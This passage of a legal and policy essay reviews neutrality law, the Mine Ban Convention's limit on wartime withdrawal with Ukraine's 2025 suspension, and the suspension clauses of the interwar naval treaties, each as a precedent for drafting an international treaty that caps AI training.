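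Ukraine had little to lose at first, because its navy had already lost about three-quarters of its strength when Russia took Crimea. The harm to Ukraine became clear after Britain gave it two minehunters. In January 2024 Turkey refused to let them through because Article 19 bars belligerents' warships. The refusal looks legally right, since the ships had become Ukrainian and could hardly count as returning to bases where they had never served. But it kept out ships meant to clear mines that endanger everyone's shipping. They are still in Portsmouth, along with two more from Belgium and the Netherlands, while Turkey, Bulgaria and Romania run their own mine-clearing group.

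NATO members outside the region have sent no warships into the Black Sea since the closure. This suits Turkey, which wants the coastal states to manage security there, and it gives Russia a reason to tolerate the arrangement. Russia has repeatedly hinted that it is watching whether these NATO members continue to keep their warships out.

The restrictions remain in force. On 28 October 2026 the defence minister, Yaşar Güler, said Turkey would keep applying the current rules as long as the present situation lasted, according to BlackSeaNews' *Туреччина не відкриє для військових кораблів свої протоки* (2026). An official told de Waal that Turkey would want a durable truce or a settlement, not just a ceasefire, before lifting the restrictions. Güler credits the policy with keeping the war from spreading, but merchant ships are still in danger. Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye, Bulgaria, Romania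 condemn Black Sea ship attacks* reports that, also on 28 October, he and the Bulgarian and Romanian defence ministers condemned attacks on commercial vessels in the Black Sea.

Turkey has kept this up for almost five years because it physically controls the only sea entrance, can see every ship and benefits from enforcing the rules. Few states are in that position for AI, although the suppliers of advanced chips and cloud computing come closest.

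### What neutral states owe under the 1907 rules

Montreux covers one waterway, while the general law of neutrality comes mainly from two Hague Conventions of 1907, number V on war on land and number XIII on war at sea. Governments accepted them in peacetime, but the duties begin only when other states go to war, the feature of neutrality that the International Law Commission singled out in 2011. Lawyers generally treat the core rules as customary law, which also binds states that never joined the conventions.

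A neutral government has to do three sorts of things: stay out, keep the belligerents out and treat both sides alike.

- It may not supply a belligerent with warships, ammunition or "war material of any kind" (Convention XIII, Article 6).
- It must stop belligerents from moving troops or convoys of munitions across its territory, recruiting there or setting up military radio stations (Convention V, Articles 2 to 5).
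- If belligerent troops take refuge on its territory, it must intern them (Convention V, Article 11).
- It must use the means it has to stop anyone in its jurisdiction from fitting out a ship that it has reason to believe will fight a state with which it is at peace (Convention XIII, Article 8).

Private companies have much more freedom. Under Article 7 of Convention V, a neutral state need not stop them from exporting arms, or anything else an army can use, to either side. It may restrict the trade, but Article 9 requires it to apply the same restrictions to both belligerents. Turkish officials relied on this kind of distinction in 2022. Ukraine was using Bayraktar drones while Turkey was closing the Straits to both navies, and the officials pointed out that a private company had sold the drones.

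The distinction made more sense in 1907, when governments interfered less in the arms trade. Most now require an export licence for every sale of weapons. If a government approves each shipment to one side and refuses the other, the trade is hard to describe as purely private.

### Arming Ukraine

The United States and many European governments have given Ukraine tanks, artillery, air-defence missiles and fighter aircraft, often from their own stocks, and have given Russia none. Article 6 of Convention XIII, read on its own, forbids a neutral state to give weapons to either side.

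Their defenders make two main arguments. The first is that the law now permits "qualified" neutrality, in which a state may favour the victim of an unlawful attack without joining the war. The US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* takes this view. The idea gained ground after governments renounced aggressive war in the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, and the United States used it to justify helping Britain before entering the Second World War. The second argument is that the UN Charter allows other states to fight alongside Ukraine in collective self-defence, so it would be odd if the law forbade them to do less by sending weapons.

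Both arguments are strong in this case because Russia's responsibility is so clear. On 2 March 2022, 141 states voted in the UN General Assembly to deplore its aggression. It is harder to say who would identify the aggressor in the next war. The Security Council has made no finding of aggression against Russia, which has a veto. If each neutral state judges for itself, two of them could arm opposite sides and both claim to be obeying the law.

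Some governments still apply the older rules. In 2022 Switzerland, citing neutrality, refused to let Germany send Swiss-made ammunition to Ukraine, although it had joined the European Union's sanctions against Russia. But the ban on government supplies has weakened considerably in wars where one side is obviously the victim.

A state does not become a belligerent merely by breaking a duty of neutrality. The injured side may protest or take lawful countermeasures, but it has no right to attack a state just for donating weapons. The status of a government that helps plan particular strikes is less clear, and providing AI services that select targets could bring a supplier closer to being a belligerent.

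### Cloud computing, data and AI services

Convention V of 1907 covers one kind of information service. Under Article 8, a neutral state need not stop belligerents from using telegraph cables, telephone lines or radio equipment, whether the state or a company owns them. If it does restrict their use, it must treat both sides equally.

Most legal writing on computing starts from this rule. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, the expert study of cyber operations, applies it to the internet, so a neutral state need not block military messages that cross its networks. The experts disagreed about messages that carry a cyber weapon, which some compared to a convoy of munitions. Under the American manual, a neutral state need not block even these on public networks. France reached a similar conclusion in a 2019 statement of its legal views, reasoning that neutrality prohibits only the physical transit of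 troops and convoys.

Besides sending messages, a belligerent can use a cloud server to store intelligence, train a model or run software that chooses targets. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* holds that a neutral state may not knowingly let belligerents conduct hostile operations from cyber infrastructure on its territory. This rule clearly covers a cyberattack launched from a data centre in a neutral state, but it is much less clear whether it covers a model running there that recommends targets for aircraft a thousand kilometres away.

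Who pays for a service can matter as much as what the service does. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network, has carried Ukrainian military communications throughout the war. Article 8 clearly covers a direct sale by SpaceX. But Poland's government has paid for many of Ukraine's subscriptions, and a government that buys a service for one side looks more like a supplier than a neutral party. The table applies the 1907 rules to some likely cases, leaving out the exception for victims of aggression.

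| What a belligerent receives | Likely position of the neutral state |
|---|---|
| Drones from a private company | It may allow the sale, and must apply any restriction to both sides |
| Drones from the neutral government's stocks | Forbidden |
| Military messages carried over a public network | Allowed |
| Commercial servers in the neutral state, used to run a targeting model | Disputed, and harder to defend if the government knows |
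| Time on a government supercomputer, used to train a military model | Probably forbidden, if computing counts as war material |

A company that trains a targeting model to a belligerent's order in a neutral state's data centre is doing something rather like fitting out a warship. The duty of neutral states to prevent such fitting out grew out of the dispute over the *Alabama*, a ship built in Birkenhead that raided Union shipping for the Confederacy. In 1872 arbitrators ordered Britain to pay the United States $15.5 million, chiefly for failing to stop the ship's departure. By analogy, neutral governments would have a duty to look into large military training runs on their territory. But Article 8 of Convention XIII refers only to ships, and a company could reply that it is exporting an ordinary product under Article 7 of Convention V. That reply is probably good enough under the existing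 rules, so an AI treaty would need an explicit provision to require neutral states to stop such runs.

Neutrality law also does not cover wars against armed groups, because it applies only to wars between states. In August 2025 The Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud, mostly on servers in the Netherlands. Microsoft investigated and cut off some of the unit's cloud and AI services the following month. It acted under its own terms of service, which prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, not because neutrality law required the Dutch government to intervene.

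## The Mine Ban Convention and limits on leaving a treaty during war

Several treaties on weapons and the conduct of war prevent a state at war from escaping their rules by withdrawing once the fighting starts. The limit on withdrawal in the 1997 Mine Ban Convention, also called the Ottawa Convention, has had the hardest test, because Ukraine has been trying to get around it since 2025.

The convention bans anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person touches them or comes near. Its parties undertake "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, stockpile or transfer them. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten, though they can ask for more time to clear it. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) counts 162 parties, which together have destroyed more than 55 million mines. The United States, China and Russia have never joined.

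### Six months, or the end of the war

Any party may withdraw under Article 20. It must notify the other parties, the UN Security Council and the convention's depositary, the UN Secretary-General, who receives and circulates formal notices. It must also explain its reasons in full, but nobody has to accept them. The withdrawal takes effect six months after the depositary receives the notice. But if the state is "engaged in an armed conflict" when the six months run out, it remains bound until the conflict ends, under Article 20(3).

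A state can leave the convention on time only if it is not at war on the last day of the six-month notice period. A state already at war when it gives notice can therefore leave on time if the war ends before that day. But if a state gives notice in peacetime, is attacked in the fifth month and is still fighting when the period ends, it cannot. It makes no difference who started the war or whether the enemy has joined the convention.

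At the final negotiations in Oslo in 1997, the United States sought a right to withdraw if attacked, and Venezuela had wanted to keep the option of using mines if its security and territory were seriously threatened, according to *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* (Velin, 1997). The Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Landmine Treaty* says the United States later asked for a nine-year delay to some duties and left the talks when the other states refused.

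The International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), the coalition that led the push for the treaty, says the negotiators also rejected an exception very close to what Ukraine now wants. According to the ICBL (2025), the proposal would have let a party use mines temporarily, for national security, in a conflict with an armed group or a state outside the convention, and an overwhelming majority opposed it. Velin records that the conference never held a vote, so the size of that majority is an impression, but the convention contains no such exception.

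### Exit locks in other treaties

Limits on leaving a treaty during war are common in humanitarian law, but differences in their wording could determine whether a particular state is free to leave.

| Treaty | Notice | The lock applies if the state is at war | The state is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Conventions (1949) | One year | When it gives notice | After the conclusion of peace and the release and return of protected people |
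| Additional Protocol I (1977), Article 99 | One year | When the notice runs out | After the conflict or occupation, and the final release and return of protected people |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (1980), Article 9 | One year | When the notice runs out | As under Protocol I, and in some cases only after UN peacekeepers in the area have finished their work |
| Mine Ban Convention (1997), Article 20 | Six months | When the notice runs out | At the end of the armed conflict |
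| Second Protocol on cultural property (1999), Article 45 | One year | When the notice runs out | After hostilities and the return of cultural property |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008), Article 20 | Six months | When the notice runs out | At the end of the armed conflict |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017), Article 17 | Twelve months | When the notice runs out | When it is no longer a party to an armed conflict |

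The Geneva Conventions, the oldest treaties in the table, have the largest gap in their limits on wartime withdrawal, because they test whether a state is in conflict when it gives notice. Suppose a state at peace gives notice in January, is attacked in April and is still fighting the following January. Its withdrawal takes effect in the middle of the war. It would still be bound under every later treaty in the table, because Protocol I moved the test to the end of the notice period and the treaties that followed kept it there.

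Whether a state can leave a treaty during a war also depends on the kind of war. Protocol I prevents a state from leaving during wars between states, occupations and certain struggles for self-determination, so a government fighting an ordinary civil war could leave. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons originally covered the same situations, but a 2001 amendment added civil wars for states that accept it. The Mine Ban Convention refers simply to "an armed conflict", which on the usual definition includes civil wars. It would also prevent a state from leaving while fighting an armed group abroad.

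The nuclear weapons treaty has the strictest wording. A withdrawing state remains bound until it is no longer a party to *an* armed conflict, so a second war that begins before the first one ends would keep it bound. The Mine Ban Convention refers to the end of *the* armed conflict, so a state could argue that only the first war counts. The nuclear treaty also lets a state withdraw only if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. No state with nuclear weapons has joined the treaty, so these limits do not affect the countries whose withdrawal would matter most.

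### How Ukraine came to suspend the convention

Ukraine ratified the convention in 2005. It reported a stockpile of 6.4 million mines in 2006 and still had 5.9 million in 2013, three years after the deadline for destroying them. These figures come from *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine's Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (Articles of War, 2025), which Inna Zavorotko and Oleksii Plotnikov, two lawyers at Ukraine's defence ministry, wrote in a personal capacity. The stockpile fell to 3.4 million by 2020, while Ukraine was already fighting Russian-backed forces in the east.

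Russia has used at least thirteen types of anti-personnel mine since its full-scale invasion in 2022. Ukraine has not fully complied with the ban. It has been investigating reports that its forces fired mines by rocket into the area around Izium in 2022, when Russia held the city. Human Rights Watch's *States Should Protect Civilians, Defend International Law* treats it as established that Ukraine has used mines, though to an unclear extent.

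On 29 June 2025 President Volodymyr Zelenskyy signed a decree on withdrawing from the convention. The foreign ministry's statement that day, which Petrenko (2025) quotes in *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention*, gave three connected grounds:

- Circumstances had changed in a way that nobody could have foreseen when Ukraine joined.
- The convention restricted Ukraine's right to self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter.
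- Russia had never joined, so its heavy use of mines gave it an "asymmetric advantage".

Under the convention, an ordinary withdrawal could not have taken effect while Ukraine was still at war. By the time the government sent a bill to parliament on 11 July, it had changed the plan from withdrawal to suspension. According to the explanatory note, as Zavorotko and Plotnikov translate it, Ukraine still shared the convention's principles and meant to comply again once the military threat was over. Parliament passed the bill on 15 July with 299 votes from the 334 members present. Zelenskyy signed it the same day, and it took effect on 17 July.

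On 18 July, Ukraine sent the UN Secretary-General a one-sentence notice that it had suspended the convention "as of July 17, 2025". The notice cites the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties but doesn't name an article. The bill had relied on Article 62, which deals with fundamental changes of circumstances.

### The case against the suspension

The Mine Ban Convention has no provision on suspension, and Ukraine takes this to mean that it can use the general law of treaties. Article 42 of the Vienna Convention allows a state to suspend a treaty only under the treaty's own terms or under the Vienna Convention itself, so Ukraine needs a ground in the Vienna Convention.

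In Articles of War's *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026), the Geneva law professor Robert Kolb argues that a state entitled to withdraw must also be entitled to the milder step of suspending, but only on the same conditions. One condition is that a withdrawal by a state at war cannot take effect until the war ends. On his reading, Ukraine's suspension is not void but is delayed until then, when it would be of no use to Ukraine. This seems right, because otherwise any state at war could avoid the delay by calling its withdrawal a suspension.

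Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, in *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty "Suspension"* (2025), rely more on the promise never to use mines "under any circumstances". The phrase comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention and covers war as well as peace. But it would not have kept Ukraine in the treaty on its own, because it only governs what a party may do while it is bound. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a party leave on 90 days' notice, even during a war, despite containing the same phrase. How long a party to the Mine Ban Convention stays bound depends on the lock. The ICBL adds that a suspension could amount to a reservation (an opt-out from part of a treaty), which Article 19 forbids.

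Most of the grounds in the Vienna Convention plainly do not fit. The other parties have not agreed to a suspension or replaced the convention with a new treaty. Russia cannot breach a convention it never joined, and rules that protect people do not depend on reciprocity anyway. Ukraine is physically able to comply. That leaves Article 62, which sets several conditions:

- The change must be fundamental, and the parties must not have foreseen it.
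- The earlier circumstances must have been an essential basis of the state's consent.
- The change must radically transform the extent of the duties it still has to perform.

Ukraine argued in its bill that it had joined the convention in reliance on the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it. Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic reply that Ukraine could have foreseen a war of some kind. Kolb points out that Article 62 depends on whether the parties did foresee the change, not on whether they could have, and that somebody would have to prove this. He thinks the invasion might conceivably qualify, although he knows of no international tribunal that has accepted such a plea since the Vienna Convention came into force.

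The American law professor Duncan Hollis gives a better answer on foresight in Articles of War's *Ukraine and the Future of the Ottawa Convention*, where he observes that the negotiators clearly expected war to tempt states to leave and wrote Article 20(3) to stop them. Ukraine could still argue that nobody imagined an invasion on this scale by one of the states that had guaranteed its security. But the last condition is harder to meet, because the invasion made the ban on mines a far heavier burden for Ukraine without changing what the ban requires.

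Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic also argue that Article 62 is unavailable in war. Under Article 73, the Vienna Convention "shall not prejudge" questions about a treaty that arise from the outbreak of hostilities between states, and they cite a leading commentary that treats this as an exception to Article 62. But if Article 73 takes wartime questions out of the Vienna Convention, Ukraine's critics also lose the closed list in Article 42. Customary law would then apply. The International Law Commission's 2011 articles, the best guide to it, leave room for a change of circumstances but also give effect to a treaty's own provisions on war. Under either the Vienna Convention or customary law, the dispute therefore depends on the Mine Ban Convention's own limit on withdrawal during war.

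Even with valid grounds, Ukraine could not have suspended the convention immediately. Article 65 of the Vienna Convention requires a state to notify the other parties and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months. If another party objects, the states must seek a peaceful settlement. Ukraine dated its suspension from the day before it gave notice. Belgium, Austria and Switzerland objected on 17 October 2025, just within the three-month period.

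### The case for Ukraine

Zavorotko and Plotnikov defend Ukraine's suspension of the convention as well as such a difficult position allows. They accept that the outbreak of war alone does not justify suspension, because the convention was meant to apply in war. But they claim that Ukraine also faces the collapse of the security guarantees it relied on, and an enemy whose leaders allegedly intend to destroy it as a nation. They stress too that Ukraine remains a party to the convention. Under Article 72 of the Vienna Convention, a suspending state must not do anything that would obstruct the treaty's return to operation.

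The two lawyers also have a fair complaint about the other parties. In 2016 and 2018 Ukraine asked those parties to address the problem of a member under attack from a state outside the convention, and according to the lawyers it got no reply. During part of that time Ukraine was destroying mines while Russia was laying them. The lawyers think no other party has ever reduced its stock of mines during a war.

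Self-defence is probably Ukraine's best legal argument. Few states have had a clearer claim to be the victim under the International Law Commission's Article 14, on suspending treaties in self-defence, but that article does not override provisions designed for wartime. The Mine Ban Convention is only partly a wartime treaty. Kolb calls it primarily a disarmament treaty, and a humanitarian one in so far as it bans the *use* of mines. Ukraine could therefore argue that the bans on production and stockpiling were not designed for wartime and that it may suspend them.

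That would be a reasonable argument for stockpiling mines, but Ukraine wants to lay them, and the ban on use is the part of the convention most obviously written for war. Hollis adds that a state's right to fight has never changed the rules on how it may fight. He also rejects a plea of necessity. A state cannot make that plea where the duty itself rules it out, as the words "never under any circumstances" appear to do.

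The strongest points in Ukraine's favour are practical. Its parliament judged that mines had helped to stop Ukraine's offensive and would help to stop Russia's, and no court can overrule it. Zavorotko and Plotnikov observe that the only forum is the meeting of the parties, which cannot give a binding judgment.

### What the parties decided

That meeting took place in Geneva from 1 to 5 December 2025. Ukraine did not attend, according to *Global Mine Ban Treaty Meeting Ends with Withdrawals by Five States* (Donmez, 2025). The ICBL had urged the parties to avoid soft wording, such as a statement that the convention did "not provide for" suspension, because Ukraine could accept that and continue its suspension. The parties followed this advice and affirmed that the convention "does not allow the suspension of its operation and consequently ..." (Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, *Final report*,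 2025).

The rest of the decision is mild. The parties addressed Ukraine "as a State Party", which implies that it is still bound, and asked it to continue a cooperative dialogue. They did not condemn Ukraine or set a deadline. They separately listed Ukraine and Greece as failing to comply with the duty to destroy stockpiled mines.

Few governments went further by themselves. The report lists formal objections to the UN Secretary-General from Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, Norway and Colombia. Ireland objected directly to Ukraine, while France, New Zealand, Australia and Britain sent communications or made statements. Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* counts New Zealand as a sixth formal objector. Either way, only a small minority of the 165 other parties objected formally, perhaps because many support Ukraine in the war and did not want to embarrass it. The parties' collective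 decision is still good evidence of how they understand the lock, and it makes it harder for another state to defend an attempt at suspension.

The convention's presidency later called on Ukraine to keep carrying out its obligations, but Global Rift reports that in December 2026 Ukraine still regarded the convention as suspended for the duration of the war. The parties scheduled their next annual meeting for 30 November to 4 December 2026, again in Geneva.

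Meanwhile, the harm from mines has grown. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports at least 6,929 people killed or injured worldwide in 2025, the most since 2020. At least 84 per cent were civilians. Almost a quarter of Ukraine's territory may be contaminated with mines and other explosives.

The limit on leaving during war kept Ukraine legally bound and gave other governments a clear rule to cite, but there is little sign that it changed what Ukraine was prepared to do. Ukraine chose to suspend the convention's operation instead of ignoring the rule, which suggests that it cared about appearing lawful. The suspension also left it a way to return to full compliance.

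### Five states that left in peacetime

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all border Russia, and all left the convention without legal difficulty because none of them was at war.

| State | Notice received | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
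| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

In *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, Abramson (2026) calls the five withdrawals the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Human Rights Watch deplores the withdrawals but accepts that they were lawful. The treaty's parties noted them "with regret" and recorded that the five countries had promised to keep respecting humanitarian law.

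If Russia had invaded Poland on 19 February 2026, the convention would have bound Poland for the whole war, but if the invasion had come two days later, Poland would have been free to lay mines. A state that has left the convention faces few other rules against mines, since Hollis doubts that the ban has become customary law when so many military powers have stayed outside it.

On the day Poland left the convention, its deputy defence minister said the country would use anti-personnel mines to defend its eastern border. Poland also plans to manufacture them, according to Arab News' *Poland withdraws from treaty banning antipersonnel mines* (2026), which reported both plans. In October 2026 Estonia's parliament lifted a ban on moving the mines through the country, as Ukrinform (2026) reported.

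### Does a lock make states leave early?

An exit lock takes away a state's right to leave a treaty when it is most likely to want to. A government that fears an invasion therefore has a reason to leave before one begins.

A simple calculation shows how strong that reason could be. Suppose a government puts the probability of war at *p*, and thinks that every month of fighting without mines would cost it *c*. Leaving now would damage its reputation by an amount *K*. If the treaty had six months' notice and no lock, the government could wait, give notice on the first day of the war and go without mines for only six months. With a lock, it would go without them for the whole war, which lasts *T* months. It should leave early if

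without a lock: *p* × *c* × 6 > *K*

with a lock: *p* × *c* × *T* > *K*

For a four-year war, *T* is 48 months, eight times as long. If a government would leave a treaty without a lock once it put the chance of war at 40 per cent, it would leave one with a lock at 5 per cent.

The real effect is probably smaller. An army wants its minefields ready before an invasion, but a party to the convention may not make or store mines. A state that waited for war would have to start production during the fighting, even if it could leave the treaty immediately. The first months of a war are often the most dangerous, so the formula gives them too little weight. Both points give a state that fears invasion reason to leave early, whether or not the treaty blocks withdrawal during war.

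The five withdrawals fit this explanation at least as well. In its notice to the United Nations (2025), Poland argued that staying in would put it at a "grave disadvantage", because an enemy might exploit the asymmetry. That would be a reason to leave any ban that Russia had not joined. The rejection of Ukraine's suspension cannot have prompted the exits either, because all five governments gave notice before the first formal objections in October 2025. But they could all read Article 20(3), and they had watched Ukraine fight for three years under a ban it could not lawfully leave. It is reasonable to think that this rule influenced the timing of the withdrawals, but nobody has shown how much.

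Lithuania's earlier departure from the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which took effect in March 2025, fits the same pattern. Norway is an exception, because it also has a land border with Russia and faces the same limit on withdrawing during war, but has stayed in the Mine Ban Convention and objected to Ukraine's suspension.

Kolb also worries that limits on leaving a treaty during war may discourage states from joining. Only two states, the Marshall Islands and Tonga, joined the Mine Ban Convention between 2017 and the end of 2025, but most of the likely members had joined long before. Lebanon joined in 2026 while there was fighting on its territory, and Matúšů (2026), in *Intersessional meetings of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention Geneva, 15-18 June 2026*, praised its courage. Lebanon had more reason than most states to fear being unable to leave, so its decision suggests that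 this fear is not decisive.

Removing the lock would have drawbacks. Human Rights Watch warns that states may find it too risky to make commitments if they expect others to drop theirs suddenly, and a ban that lapses six months into every long war would offer much less to the states that stay. A longer notice period also involves a tradeoff, which the drafters of an AI treaty would face too. With twelve months' notice, as in the nuclear weapons treaty, the Baltic states would have remained bound until June 2026, and an attack before then could have locked them in. But a government that understood this would also have had to decide sooner, on weaker evidence that war was coming.

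## Arms treaties that relax in war and arms treaties that never lapse

Ukraine suspended the Mine Ban Convention although no clause in the convention allowed it to. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s did allow a party that went to war to stop observing most or all of their limits, whereas the later bans on biological and chemical weapons make no exception for war. The naval treaties are the closest precedent for a cap on AI training, because they limited how much military capability a state could build rather than how it could fight.

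### What the Washington Treaty capped

The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty on 6 February 1922. It capped the total tonnage of each power's aircraft carriers and capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The long-term ceilings below come from the treaty text, published in Foreign Relations of the United States as *Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy* (1922).

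| Power | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. Other warships could not exceed 10,000 tons, but each power could build as many of them as it liked.

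The Washington Naval Treaty did not limit aircraft. New Zealand's delegate, John Salmond (1922), regretted in *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments* that the powers had restricted battleships but not aircraft, which he expected to become the battleship's most formidable enemy. Aircraft later sank many of the battleships lost in the Second World War. A cap on training computation could fail in a similar way if developers learned to build stronger models with less computation.

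The United States gave up 30 capital ships totalling 845,740 tons, more than it kept. Fifteen were still under construction, and it had already spent $332 million on them. Britain gave up 20 ships and Japan 18.

Other articles closed loopholes. Shipyards in the five countries could not build oversized warships for other countries, and the five could not sell or give their own warships to foreign navies. In peacetime they could not prepare merchant ships for conversion into warships, except by strengthening the decks to carry guns of up to 6-inch calibre.

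Salmond described the treaty's main purpose as financial. Britain had been planning four battleships at about £10 million each, and rivals would soon have built better ones. He also thought ending the competition would reduce the temptation to attack a rival before it grew too strong. He read the treaty as leaving states free to fight with anything they had, and limiting only "the weapons which they may prepare for that purpose in time of peace".

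A suspension clause made sense in a treaty meant to protect peacetime budgets and prevent a first strike, because neither aim applied once war had begun. An AI treaty would have different aims. If governments cap training because they fear losing control of a very powerful model, that danger continues during a war and probably grows.

### Article XXII and the two duties that survived

Suppose Japan had gone to war with a state outside the treaty in 1930. Article XXII would have worked as follows:

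1. Japan decides that the war affects the naval defence of its national security. Nobody else has to agree.
2. It notifies the other four powers that the emergency requires suspension. It may then ignore nearly all its limits until hostilities end.
3. The other four consult on temporary changes to the treaty among themselves.
4. If they cannot agree, any of them may also suspend its duties by giving notice, even though it is at peace.
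5. When hostilities end, all five meet to consider changes to the treaty.

The article does not specify whom the war must be against. Salmond thought it presumably also covered a war between two of the five.

Two duties continued during a suspension. Article XIII prohibited a power from turning a ship marked for scrapping back into a warship, except for a few hulls it was allowed to convert into aircraft carriers. Article XVII prohibited a power at war from using warships that its shipyards were building for another country or had finished but not delivered.

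The reasons for protecting these two are not in the treaty, but they are fairly easy to infer. Without Article XIII, a government could have dragged out the scrapping, or kept an old battleship as a gunnery target, and put the guns back when war came. Japan later showed how useful a preserved hull could be. Under the 1930 London Naval Treaty, it reduced the battlecruiser *Hiei* to a training ship. It began rebuilding the ship in late 1936, as the treaties were expiring, and had it back in the battle fleet by 1940.

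Article XVII applied only in war, so it would have been pointless if a belligerent could suspend it. It stopped a country with large shipyards from filling them with foreign orders and seizing the ships when fighting started. Britain had seized ships in this way on 31 July 1914, when Winston Churchill took the *Reşadiye*, a new battleship built for the Ottoman Empire. Conlin's *Our Dear Reşadiye* summarises the usual account, in which the seizure helped push the Ottomans into an alliance with Germany. The treaty does not mention the episode, but its drafters almost certainly remembered it.

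Both articles concerned ships already built or under construction. A new battleship took several years to build, so a power that suspended the treaty would still have fought the first part of the war with roughly the fleet the treaty allowed. Refitting old ships or seizing foreign ones would have been much faster.

A large training run takes only months, so a suspension clause copied from Article XXII could undo a training cap early in a war. If drafters had to accept such a clause, they could at least base exemptions on the two protected articles, so that a belligerent would still be forbidden to bring back a model it had agreed to retire or to seize computing capacity it hosted for foreign customers.

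### The 1936 treaty and September 1939

Japan gave notice in December 1934, which ended the Washington Treaty for all five powers on 31 December 1936. No major naval war had tested Article XXII by then.

Britain, France and the United States signed a weaker replacement in London in March 1936. According to the text in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, it limited the size and guns of each type of ship but not a fleet's total tonnage. It also required each party to send the others the details of a new warship at least four months before starting to build it. Japan stayed out, but Italy joined in December 1938, when its ambassador was due to sign, according to the Poverty Bay Herald's *London Naval Treaty* (1938).

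The limits began to loosen before the war. Article 25 let the parties exceed them if a country outside the treaty built larger ships, and Japan refused to disclose whether it was doing so. The US State Department's *Protocol signed June 30, 1938, by the United States, France* and Britain records that the three countries responded by agreeing to raise the maximum size of a battleship to 45,000 tons.

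Article 24 allowed a party at war to suspend "any or all" of its duties if it considered that the war materially affected the naval requirements of its defence. Unlike Article XXII, it protected no duties from suspension, but it was stricter in requiring the party to specify which duties it needed to suspend. Suspended duties were also harder to restore. The 1922 treaty had allowed suspension only "for the period of hostilities", but Article 24 required the parties to consult after the war to fix a date for the duties to resume.

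Britain used the clause on 3 September 1939, the day it declared war on Germany. Its note, quoted in the US State Department's reply to the British ambassador (1939), suspended all of Britain's duties under the treaty and gave the state of war as the only reason. A later US State Department letter (1939) records identical notes for India on 6 September and for Australia and New Zealand on 11 September.

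France suspended the treaty on 10 September in a note that Bullitt (1939), the American ambassador in Paris, passed to Washington in *The Ambassador in France (Bullitt) to the Secretary of State*. Canada followed on 11 September, as Simmons (1939) reported in *The Chargé in Canada (Simmons) to the Secretary of State*.

The United States also suspended its treaty duties, although it was neutral. In a telegram of 21 September, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in France (Bullitt)*, Secretary of State Cordell Hull cited the duty to consult and asked what France planned to do. He also announced that the United States intended to suspend its own duties because several other parties had already done so. It suspended all of them on 2 October, as Hull (1939) informed London in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*. Washington was still asking Italy what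 it intended to do.

Within thirty days, every party except perhaps Italy had suspended the whole treaty. Those parties stopped even the exchange of building plans, though continuing it would have burdened a neutral power little. The treaty expired on 31 December 1942, during the war, so the suspended duties never resumed.

The episode is a strong reason not to put an "any or all" clause in an AI treaty. The parties had a procedure for partial suspension but did not use it. Reporting ended along with the limits, and one side's lawful suspension gave a neutral state its reason to do the same. Britain, France and the United States already knew that Japan was outside the treaty and might be building larger ships, so they had less to lose by dropping it than parties to a treaty that included every major power would. Even so, drafters who want inspections to continue in wartime should exempt them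 from suspension.

### Relief clauses in aviation, trade and human rights law

Many treaties outside arms control also let states do more in war or an emergency than they otherwise could. Three well-known clauses differ in how far a state can decide for itself whether it may use them.

| Clause | When it applies | Who judges | Duties it expressly protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Convention on civil aviation (1944), Article 89 | War, or a national emergency that a state declares and notifies | Mainly the state | None |
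| General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT, 1947), Article XXI | "War or other emergency in international relations", among other cases | The state decides what is necessary, but trade panels have reviewed whether an emergency exists | None |
| International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966), Article 4 | An officially proclaimed emergency that threatens the life of the nation | The state first, then a UN committee | Seven groups of rights |

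Article 89 of the Chicago Convention preserves the "freedom of action" of states affected by a war, whether they are fighting or neutral. A government can therefore close its airspace without breaking its promises to foreign airlines. But the article may not release states from all their duties under the convention. In May 2025 the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization found Russia responsible under international air law for the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 in 2014, although fighting was under way in eastern Ukraine at the time.

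Governments dispute how much freedom Article XXI of the GATT gives them. It allows a state to take action that it "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, and the United States maintains that no panel may second-guess such a decision. A World Trade Organization panel disagreed in 2019, when Ukraine challenged Russian restrictions on goods crossing Russia. The panel decided for itself whether an emergency existed, found that one did, and ruled for Russia. In 2022 other panels found no emergency and rejected the American defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium. A wartime exception in an AI treaty would cause the same dispute unless the drafters stated which parts a tribunal could review.

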